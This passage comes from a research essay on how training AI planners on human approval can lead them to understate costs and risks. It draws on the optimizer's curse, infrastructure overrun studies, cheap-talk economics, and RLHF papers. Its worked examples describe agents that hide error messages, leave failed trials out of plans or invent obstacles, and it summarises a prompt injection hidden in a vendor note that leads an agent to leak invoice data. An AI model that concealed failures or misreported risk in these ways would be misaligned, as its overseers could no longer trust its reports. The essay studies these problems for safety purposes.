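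Favouritism can't be the main explanation for these estimates, because they were too high whichever model did the rating and whichever wrote the solution. If the models were promoting their own work, they should have inflated mainly the estimates for their own solutions. GPT-5.2-Codex did rate its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than those of another company's model, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points above its own.

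Telling the models to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave better-calibrated figures. That correction would work equally well on estimates that had been deliberately skewed by a consistent amount, so its success is not evidence of what caused the overconfidence.

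Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested more directly whether models act on their own estimates. They offered each model a series of nine programming jobs, each paying \$1 for success and costing \$1 for failure. For each job, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, and every model's choices were roughly rational given those estimates. A model that overstated its chances while expecting to fail should have declined more jobs.

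I take this as evidence for error over shading, but only moderate evidence, because each model gave its odds and its decision together and may have just kept the two consistent. Training could also have changed both what the model writes and what it acts on. Experience during the experiment helped some models much more than others. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs, which is the right share, while GPT-4.1 had hardly changed.

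None of these studies includes the twin, a planner without approval training, so none shows that training on approval caused the low figures. The tested models can't serve as the twin either, because developers usually train released chat models partly on human ratings. In the formula's terms, the studies measure the sum of error and shading.

### Picking the lowest of several honest estimates

Selecting the lowest estimate can produce overruns even when the planners are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose five planners independently estimate a job that will cost \$100,000. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of \$20,000. The lowest of the five will on average be 1.163 standard deviations, or about \$23,300, below the true cost. If the company picks that plan, it will be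 quoted about \$76,700 on average.

| Estimates to choose from | Average of the lowest | Chance that the lowest is under \$100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$100,000 | 50% |
| 2 | \$88,700 | 75% |
| 3 | \$83,100 | 87.5% |
| 5 | \$76,700 | 97% |
| 10 | \$69,200 | 99.9% |

Every planner here may have reported its evidence faithfully. If the one that quoted \$76,700 saw an unusually smooth trial run, its figure matches the evidence it had and is not an understatement in the sense used so far, but the company will still overspend.

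The result doesn't depend on the bell curve or on the jobs being equally expensive. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for values, which carries over to costs. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of plan $i$ and $\hat{c}_i$ its estimate. Call the plan with the lowest estimate $i^*$ and the plan that is really cheapest $i'$. Then

$$c_{i^*} - \hat{c}_{i^*} \;\ge\; c_{i'} - \hat{c}_{i^*} \;\ge\; c_{i'} - \hat{c}_{i'}$$

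The left inequality holds because no plan costs less than $i'$, and the right one holds because no plan has a lower estimate than $i^*$. The last expression averages zero because the estimate for any fixed plan is unbiased, so the average overrun on the chosen plan is at least zero.

The size of the overrun depends on how much the plans' true costs differ. When they differ widely, the plan with the lowest estimate is usually the one with the lowest true cost, so luck affects the choice less and the average overrun is smaller. Smith and Winkler's original figures greatly overstated this reduction because of an error in their simulation, which they reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). For three plans that really cost \$80,000, \$100,000 and \$120,000, with the same \$20,000 of noise, the original figures imply an average overrun of about \$4,400 and the corrected ones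 about \$10,800. The company still picks the plan with the lowest true cost 73% of the time.

Selection has a smaller effect when the estimates share mistakes. Five plans from one AI planner probably rest on the same assumptions about copying speed, so their errors rise and fall together and differ less from plan to plan. With a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of estimates, the average overrun on the \$100,000 job halves, to about \$11,600. If the shared assumption is too optimistic, all five plans will be low, but the cause is then error rather than selection, and asking for more plans won't expose it.

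Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with what the decision maker expected beforehand. Suppose past jobs averaged \$100,000, and their true costs varied around that average as much as estimates typically differ from the true cost. The company should then read a quote of \$76,700 as about \$88,400. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior expectations. A company attempting its first migration has no records to base them on, unlike one that has done a hundred.

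Selection turns into shading once the choices are used for training. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the planner until it imitates the winning statements perfectly. Its proposals for a \$100,000 job, which were right on average before training, will now average \$76,700, even when the company asks for a single plan. This is an extreme case of the covariance result, in which only the lowest of five estimates earns approval. A developer who checks only approved plans would already have seen an average gap of \$23,300 before training and might not notice that its cause had changed.

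### The dispute over infrastructure costs

The people who plan railways and bridges also tend to write the cost estimates used to decide whether to build them. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimate at the time of the decision with the final cost for 258 transport projects worth \$90 billion. The final cost exceeded the estimate in 86% of them. The average overrun was 28%, ranging from 20% for roads to 45% for rail.

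Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the best explanation for the low estimates was "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". Honest mistakes, they argued, would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates. Honest forecasters would also learn from their mistakes, yet the overruns were no smaller than they had been decades earlier. Promoters gain when a project goes ahead and rarely face consequences for having been too hopeful. The direct evidence came from Martin Wachs's interviews with American transit planners, who told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's costs and raised its passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted it built. Flyvbjerg and colleagues said that their own data supported this explanation but did not conclusively prove it.

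The argument from scatter fails because the sample contains only projects that somebody decided to build, as Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) pointed out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. If a lower forecast makes approval even slightly more likely, the approved projects will overrun on average, even if the forecasts were unbiased across all candidates. In the table above, taking the lowest of three honest estimates gives an overrun 87.5% of the time, about as often as in Flyvbjerg's sample.

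Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large the effect could be using 461 candidate projects for Sweden's national transport plan. They treated the projects' listed costs and benefits as the truth, added unbiased noise, and picked the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefit to cost. When the noise had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and at 50% they cost about 30% more. Published studies report average overruns between zero and 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of that size. A stricter threshold made the overruns worse, although the chosen projects were still much better than projects picked at random.

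Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. The point about learning also still partly holds. Better forecasting should have reduced the noise, and the selection effect with it, so a flat record suggests that forecasts did not improve much. The record doesn't show why they didn't, and competition for funds may have become tougher in the meantime.

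*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) calls the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy that doesn't fit how large projects come about. The review *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes two schools, one that blames overruns on changes to a project's scope as it develops and another that blames psychology and strategy. Peter Love, a construction researcher, puts more weight on a project's scope and content than on people's behaviour. *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) also challenges the psychological explanation, arguing that the evidence for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate the time and cost of their own plans, rests on methodological artifacts.

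Changes in scope can also raise the cost of an AI plan. If the reviewer approves a migration and then asks for the customer addresses to be cleaned up too, the extra cost does not mean the estimate was too low, so $c$ stands for the cost of the plan as written. But it is hard to tell a change in scope from an underestimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues discuss a Los Angeles light rail line whose cost rose partly because the builders added safer crossings, fences and better sidewalks. They argue that promoters routinely leave out safety work that will obviously be needed later, because a project is more likely to survive without it. Similarly, adding the backup after approval is not a real change in scope if the plan needed it from the start.

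More recent Swedish data complicate the charge of lying. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, Eliasson found that the final cost was on average only 4% above the estimate at the go-ahead decision. Most of the growth in estimated cost came earlier, while planners were still working out what to build. Sweden hardly ever cancels a project at the go-ahead stage, so the decision filters out very few projects, and estimators know much more by then. The agency that prepares the estimates gains nothing in particular from low ones, because its budget doesn't depend on them, although local interests promoting a favourite project do gain.

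Eliasson thinks it may be impossible to know how much of an early underestimate comes from optimism, misrepresentation or selection. He thinks this matters little because the remedy is to reconsider projects when their costs rise, and cancel some, whatever the cause. I don't think this reasoning applies to training. Cancelling bad migrations limits the damage, but if the approval reward is lowering the estimates, the planner will keep learning to write low ones until somebody changes the reward. A developer can also find out how much each cause contributes, which a transport agency cannot, by keeping the rejected plans, running some of them, and training the twin.

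### Research ideas before and after the work

The nearest AI counterpart to this comparison of promise and outcome concerns the quality of research ideas, not their cost. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned them ideas written by either human experts or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Before the projects were carried out, expert reviewers had rated the model's ideas above the human ones. When reviewers judged the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from, the scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

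Reviewers who read only a proposal can therefore overrate AI work more than human work. The reason is less clear. The reviewers' scores were not a training reward for the model, so the result does not demonstrate shading. Selection may have contributed, because the system wrote far more ideas than it needed and an automated ranker chose among them. If the ranker scored ideas higher for the same surface qualities that appealed to the human reviewers, the ideas it chose would look better than they were. The model may also write ideas that sound stronger than they are, regardless of how they are selected.

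### Hard cases

In 1987 the company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors that the building techniques were "well proven" and that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the estimate described the best possible outcome, and the deception was letting investors take it for the average one. The World Bank called this kind of estimating the EGAP principle, for "everything goes according to plan".

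A planner can do the same without writing anything false. "If the copy runs cleanly, the migration takes one day" is true, but a reviewer who reads it as a forecast will expect one day instead of 1.4, and a plan that never mentions the bad case understates the time by omission. The sentence could come from a planner that always reports the most likely duration, or from one whose training favoured conditional phrasing because reviewers approve it. Checking whether statements are true would not detect either. A developer could instead ask reviewers who have read the plan how long they expect the work to take, and compare their answers with the evidence. If the difference grows during approval training but stays the same in the twin, it is shading.

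Other planners never estimate the risk. Wachs could ask his planners about the figures they had started with, but a planner that writes "low risk" out of habit has no earlier figure to conceal. This still meets the definition of understatement if the evidence is available. For example, if the server logs support a 10% risk, "low risk" is too low whether or not the planner calculated it.

Low estimates are harder to diagnose when the planner also avoids collecting evidence. A trial on a copy of the database might reveal lost orders, and a plan that reports lost orders wins less approval, so training can make the planner run fewer trials. Its risk statement may then match everything it knows and still be far too low, and a test that compares statements with available evidence will find nothing wrong. A more useful test compares how often the approval-trained planner and its twin run the trial.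 I would treat a lower rate in the approval-trained planner as indirect shading, since the approval reward caused it.

In the last case, a hypothetical planner overstates difficulty by making up an obstacle. It reports that the two servers' data formats are incompatible, although its own trial copy worked. The developer then gives it pairs of tasks, one described as routine maintenance and the other as moving records for a surveillance project. The planner completes fewer of the second kind, and inability can't explain the difference because the tasks in each pair are equally hard.

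An invented obstacle overstates the cost of a task, which would not normally help a planner win approval. Ruling out error therefore does not show that the approval reward caused a misreport. Something else in training, such as a learned aversion to certain kinds of work, could also be the cause, and only a comparison in which the approval reward is the sole difference would separate the two. Overstatements are also harder to catch from project records than understatements. The company learns the actual cost of a plan it carries out, but a reviewer is likely to reject a plan with an invented obstacle, so nobody learns that the work would have been easy.

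## What the reviewer cannot see, and whether suspicion can make up for it

A reviewer usually knows less than the planner. The planner may have studied the old server's logs and run a trial copy, while the reviewer has a page of text and some general ideas about migrations. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF produces when the people giving feedback see only part of what an AI system did. Its mathematics is also relevant to the objection that reviewers who know that planners understate risk can simply trust them less.

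### How good the work is and how good it looks

In the model, the actions of an AI system take the world through a sequence of states, written $\vec{s}$. Each sequence has a true value to the reviewer, the *return* $G(\vec{s})$, which adds up the rewards of the states along the way. The developer would like training to raise the policy's average return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\sim\pi}\left[G(\vec{s})\right]$$

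The AI system sees every state, but the reviewer sees only observations $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$, such as the lines of a log file. Two very different sequences of states can produce the same log. From the log, the reviewer forms a belief $B$, which assigns a probability to each possible sequence. These probabilities must add up to one, but the belief doesn't have to be reasonable.

The reviewer then compares pairs of logs and tends to prefer the one with the higher expected return under $B$, following the same logistic rule that reward models use. Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as if the reviewer had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons it therefore learns, up to a constant, the return that the reviewer *expects* after reading the log:

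$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\,'\sim B(\cdot\mid\vec{O}(\vec{s}))}\left[G(\vec{s}\,')\right], \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\sim\pi}\left[G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\right]$$

Training on this reward raises $J_{\text{obs}}$, how good the work looks on average. Real people are less consistent than the logistic rule assumes. Lang and colleagues consider the rule optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

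### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A sequence has an *overestimation error* when it looks better than it is and an *underestimation error* when it looks worse:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ are the averages of these errors under a policy $\pi$. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, with a policy $\pi^*$ that has the highest true return.

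- **Deceptive inflation**: $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a larger average overestimation error than $\pi^*$, and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$.
- **Overjustification**: $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a smaller average underestimation error than $\pi^*$, and a lower true return $J$.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's co-authors, illustrates both in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A boy's parents have told him to clean the house, but he would rather play outside. If he sweeps the dirt under the couch, that is deceptive inflation. It is overjustification if he does clean, but carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents notice it while they are trying to watch television. Proving that he is cleaning takes him extra time and annoys his parents.

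Neither definition depends on what the AI system knows or intends. Emmons says a system can learn the deception described in the paper by trial and error, without any model of the reviewer's mind. Deceptive inflation concerns what the reviewer believes, while understatement concerns what the plan states, so a plan that puts a 10% risk at 5% understates it even if the reviewer reads every 5% as 10%.

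The main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks best but is not truly the best, and that $\pi^*$ is truly the best but does not look best. Under these assumptions, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any sequence, $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$, so for any policy $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$. Writing this out for both policies and subtracting gives

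$$\left[\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\right] = \left[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\right] + \left[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\right]$$

Both brackets on the right are positive because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better but is worse, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. If overestimation has grown, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if underestimation has shrunk, it shows overjustification.

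This is an accounting result that doesn't measure how large the errors are or how often RLHF picks the wrong policy. It also describes the policy that perfect training would produce, which real training doesn't reach. An overestimate also doesn't prove that training went wrong. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which RLHF finds the best action even though that action looks better than it is.

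### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The reviewer values the driver at 1, a working CUDA installation at another 10, and a failed one at −5. The agent can add a short instruction to the installation command to discard any error messages. For the reviewer, a hidden failure is worse than an open one by a penalty $r$, which is 1 in the figures below.

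The reviewer reads only the log. A success message for CUDA means a total return of 11, and an error message means −4. A log that mentions only the driver is ambiguous. The agent may have stopped after the driver, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −5. Let $h$ be the reviewer's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. The log then looks worth

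$$h(-5) + (1-h)(1) = 1 - 6h$$

Hiding a failure looks better than admitting it whenever $1 - 6h > -4$, that is, when $h$ is below 5/6, or about 83%. For a general penalty $r$, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
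| 50% | Try CUDA openly | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the driver | **1.0** | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try CUDA openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| 10% | Try CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, a reviewer with 50% suspicion trains the agent to hide errors. The resulting policy earns 3 but appears to earn 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. In this case, raising suspicion to 90% is enough for training to select the right policy.

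When CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, but no level of suspicion gets it to do so. A trusting reviewer still trains it to hide errors, while a very suspicious one trains it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure proves that the agent isn't hiding one. The second behavior is overjustification, and it leaves the reviewer 3.5 worse off than the best policy would.

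Lang and colleagues checked the example by training reward models on the choices of a simulated reviewer. The agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the point the formula predicts. In experiments with real evaluators working under time limits, models also learned to mislead.

### A failed trial missing from a plan

Suppose the planner has run a trial copy of the database and the trial lost orders. The planner can report this in the plan or leave it out. If the plan doesn't mention a trial, the reviewer can't tell whether the planner never ran one or ran one that failed.

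As in the installation example, suppose an untested migration is worth 1 to the company, and one whose trial failed is worth −4 if the plan reports the failure and −5 if it conceals it. Omitting the failed trial then looks better to the reviewer than reporting it, unless the reviewer thinks that more than five in six plans that mention no trial are concealing a failed one. That would be extraordinary distrust for a routine migration. Reviewers who were that suspicious would push the planner towards overjustification, such as spending another day on a second full trial that only provides evidence for the reviewer.

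Applying the model to written plans goes beyond what Lang and colleagues analysed. They assume that what the reviewer sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on what the agent does. They mention a harder case, in which an AI system manages someone's money and falsely assures them that it is growing, but they leave it out of the analysis.

We can make a plan fit the model by counting the document as part of the environment. The proof still holds, because the relation between apparent and true returns doesn't depend on where the reviewer's belief came from. Emmons told Filan that he expects the same trade-off wherever a system maximises how good people believe the world to be, with or without RLHF. But a planner's claim is a different kind of evidence from a log line. The model takes the belief $B$ as given, so we can't use it to predict how a reviewer will interpret a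 planner's description of a plan as "low risk".

### A reviewer who knows the planner's habits

Suspicion works perfectly in one limiting case. Suppose the reviewer knows exactly which policy the AI system follows, understands the environment and reasons without error. Then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$ for every policy. The reviewer may misjudge a particular run, but their errors cancel across all the runs the policy produces:

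$$\mathbb{E}_{\vec{o}}\left[\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid \vec{o}, \pi]\,\right] = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi]$$

This holds even for a reviewer who sees nothing, because anyone who knows the policy can work out its average return directly. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic.

In the hard installation, a log that mentions only the driver should score 1 if it comes from a policy that stops there and −5 if it comes from one that hides failures. The reviewer in the limiting case gives the log either score, depending on the policy. A reviewer with a fixed level of suspicion gives it the same score under both policies, so no setting in the table's lower half works.

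Correcting for the average understatement doesn't remove the training pressure either. Suppose a planner always states the risk 5 points too low and the reviewer always adds 5 points back, so the reviewer's estimate is correct. A version of the plan that states 4% instead of 5% will still win more approvals, because the reviewer will read it as 9% instead of 10%. The covariance formula depends on how approval changes with the stated figure, and adding a constant to every figure barely changes that relationship. Training therefore keeps pushing the figure down, and the reviewer has to add 6 points, then 7, to stay accurate.

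There are also situations in which no pattern of ratings would make training pick the best action. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first leads to a visibly mediocre result, and the second to an equally mediocre result that looks like a good one. The third, which is the best, usually leads to the good result but occasionally to the visibly mediocre one. If the reviewer rates the good-looking result higher, training picks the second action, because its result always looks good. If the reviewer rates the visibly mediocre result higher, training picks the first, because it always leads to that result.

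### What a discount cannot recover

If the planner subtracts 5 points from every risk figure, the reviewer can recover the original numbers by adding 5 points back. But suppose that half of all migrations have a 2% risk and half have a 10% risk, and the planner writes 2% for both. A reviewer who knows this can read every 2% as 6%, which is correct on average, but can't tell the safe migrations from the dangerous ones. If the company can accept a risk of up to 5%, the reviewer will reject them all, including the half that are safe enough.

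Economists have studied this kind of loss since the 1980s under the name *cheap talk*, meaning messages that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who fully understands the sender's motives. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into. Messages can carry more information when their interests are closer. A *Corrigendum* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs some incorrect statements in the proof, but the theorem stands.

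A standard case from Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4: Cheap Talk*, adapts easily to cost estimates. Suppose a migration is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to \$100,000. The reviewer wants to set a budget equal to the true cost, while the planner wants a budget $b$ below it, and both mind a miss in proportion to its square. The boundaries $c_n$ between the ranges must then satisfy

$$c_{n+1} = 2c_n - c_{n-1} - 4b$$

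so each range is narrower by $4b$ than the range below it. With $b$ equal to \$10,000, there is room for only two ranges, "below \$70,000" and "above \$70,000". The reviewer responds with a budget of \$35,000 or \$85,000. A planner whose job costs exactly \$70,000 would like a budget of \$60,000, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Planners with cheaper jobs prefer the lower message and planners with dearer jobs the higher one.

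The reviewer's budgets are right on average, but their typical error is about \$17,600. With no statement it would be \$28,900, and with honest figures it would be zero. If the planner wanted a budget only \$1,000 too low, up to seven ranges would be possible. If it wanted a budget at least \$25,000 too low, the reviewer would learn nothing from the statement.

Approval is an even harsher case, because the planner has no target figure and gains only from approval. Wolitzky lists this among the cases where cheap talk can't be informative at all. If any statement won approval more often than the others, every planner would make it, whatever its evidence showed. These results describe players who anticipate each other, and a planner in training need not reason about anyone. But training also makes the winning statements more common until no available statement wins more often than the rest,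 so it pushes towards a similar result unless honest habits or checking prevent it.

Comparisons can stay informative even then. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so it loses nothing by truthfully naming the better good, and its advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A planner that offers two migration plans could similarly be honest about which is riskier if approval of either earns the same reward. Wolitzky doubts how robust such honesty is, because any slight preference could sway a sender with nothing at stake in the answer. A small length penalty on plans might lead the planner to recommend the shorter one.

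### When silence counts as bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end. At the other end, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Audits and penalties for false statements move a planner towards that end, and so does evidence that the planner can attach but not forge, such as an automatic log of the trial copy.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a sender who can't lie may end up revealing everything. Suppose the trial log shows the risk of the migration, which is equally likely to be 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% or 10%. If no plan included its log, the reviewer would assume a 6% risk for all of them. Planners with a 2% or 4% risk would then gain by attaching theirs. The average risk among the remaining plans is now 8%, so planners with a 6% risk attach theirs too. That raises the average of the rest to 9%, and planners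 with an 8% risk follow. Only the 10% plans are left without a log, so the reviewer correctly assumes a 10% risk whenever the log is missing. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Suspicion can make up for what the reviewer cannot see only if the reviewer draws the right conclusion from silence, and people tend not to be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in the laboratory. One player, the sender, learned a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Over 45 rounds, with players switching between the two roles, receivers kept guessing too high after silence, and senders generally took advantage of this.

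Revealing the true number after each round helped, as did telling receivers how often senders had disclosed each number. Telling them only the average disclosed number had no effect. A useful record for plan reviewers would show how often past planners had attached good and bad trial logs, but compiling it would first require finding the logs that planners left out.

Even perfectly rational suspicion fails if the reviewer doesn't know whether the planner has a log to attach. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold news whose release wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings, and studied investors who can't tell whether a silent manager has any news. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, study the same uncertainty and prove that full disclosure is never an equilibrium under it.

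Suppose that only half of the planners have run a trial. The others have nothing to attach, and the average risk of their plans is 6%. If the planners with an 8% or 10% risk also leave out their logs, the average risk among all plans without a log is

$$\frac{0.5(6) + 0.1(8) + 0.1(10)}{0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 6.9\%$$

This arrangement is stable because a planner with a 6% risk does better by attaching its log, while planners with 8% or 10% do better by withholding theirs, so that the reviewer can't tell their plans from untested ones. The reviewer's risk estimate for plans without logs is right on average, but too low for the most dangerous plans and too high for the untested ones. Planners that avoid running trials make this worse, because any missing log might then mean only that no trial was run.

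Hummel and colleagues find that a manager who only wants a high share price withholds extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news. A manager whose interests are closely aligned with investors' withholds only moderately bad news. A planner rewarded for approval is in the position of the first manager, so a reviewer who sees several modest risks in a plan shouldn't conclude that it has no serious ones.

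In this theory, the problem arises because the reviewer is unsure what the planner knows, and a developer can remove some of that uncertainty fairly easily. The system, rather than the planner, could list on the approval screen which trials the planner ran and which logs it opened. The reviewer would then know when a result was missing.

### Why a fixed reward model cannot catch up

In all of these arguments, the reviewer can learn how planners behave. A reward model can't learn this once it is trained, so it reproduces the judgments of the people who rated the old plans, including their assumptions about what a missing trial meant.

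Suppose planners rarely ran trials when the developer collected the ratings, so raters reasonably treated a plan that mentioned no trial as untested and scored it at 1. The developer then trains the planner against a reward model built on those scores. The planner starts running trials and omitting the failures, which makes plans that mention no trial much more dangerous. A person who saw three such migrations lose orders would probably start asking about trials, but the reward model still scores these plans at 1.

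A developer can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model, and Cursor's release schedule shows that this can be done within hours. But each new reward model reflects the planners that existed when people gave the ratings, and training then changes the planner again. Filan describes this to Emmons as a matching problem. If people think an AI system has an 80% chance of being deceptive, training makes it overjustify, and if they think the chance is 1%, training makes it deceive. Their estimate is right only if it leads training to produce a system that matches it, and they have to settle on the estimate before training is finished.

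Emmons and his colleagues considered having raters choose their belief strategically, by being more suspicious than the current planner deserves in order to train a better one. In the easier installation example, 90% suspicion produces a better planner with no drawback. The resulting agent always installs openly, so the ambiguous log never appears and nobody has to find out whether 90% was accurate. In the harder example, the same suspicion trains the agent to make pointless attempts.

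A more technical remedy is to give the learning system the reviewer's beliefs after each log, so that it can infer the true return. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log with or without the error-hiding instruction, so the reviewer's choices couldn't show whether the two kinds of installation deserved the same reward.

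If no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about the reviewer's beliefs do only limited damage in this method. But somebody has to specify those beliefs, and they differ from person to person. In complex settings, people don't have beliefs about every possible sequence of states.

### What a better approval screen can do

Showing reviewers more evidence may work better than asking them to be more suspicious. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests from AI agents to take a single action. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note containing hidden instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report, and the request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

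The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 assigned to each of four approval screens. Each person decided whether to approve six safe requests and six that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all. The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact command details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

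| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Between the first screen and the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31 percentage points, while approvals of safe ones fell by only 6. Reviewers who had only become more suspicious would have turned down more requests of both kinds, so most of the improvement came from reviewers telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

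Most of it also came from adding facts. The evidence that organising the same facts helps is weaker. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

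The setting was unusually favourable to careful review because half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers far more reason for suspicion than someone who meets a bad request once a month. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance. Their study also tested a different threat, in which an outsider plants instructions rather than the planner understating its own risks.

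The largest difference from plan review is that the facts on these screens were true. The design takes them from a separate recorder and never relies on the agent's account of its own actions. In a separate test without volunteers, the monitoring software behind the screen flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence for six. So even software with no stake in the decision would sometimes omit a fact the reviewer needs.

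Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could lead reviewers to trust the screen too much. They did not test such a summary, and they call a study of deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries a necessary next step. That study would be much closer to the situation of a reviewer who learns about a migration from the planner's own risk statement.

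## Evidence that training on approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct

Several experiments have rewarded language models for winning people's approval and then checked whether the models were right. None of the experiments involved plans. The models answered questions about stories, wrote short programs, advertised products or argued about politics, and their output could be checked against an independent standard in each case. The best-known experiment is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), but other researchers have since found serious faults in its setup.

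### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: correctness, which is what the developer wants; the verdict of a person with limited time; and the score used in training, which comes from an automatic substitute for that person. Training directly optimizes only this score. If the substitute misses the same errors that people miss, a model that learns to exploit it may also mislead people who had no part in its training.

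In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python solution to an algorithmic problem. The solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34 per problem.

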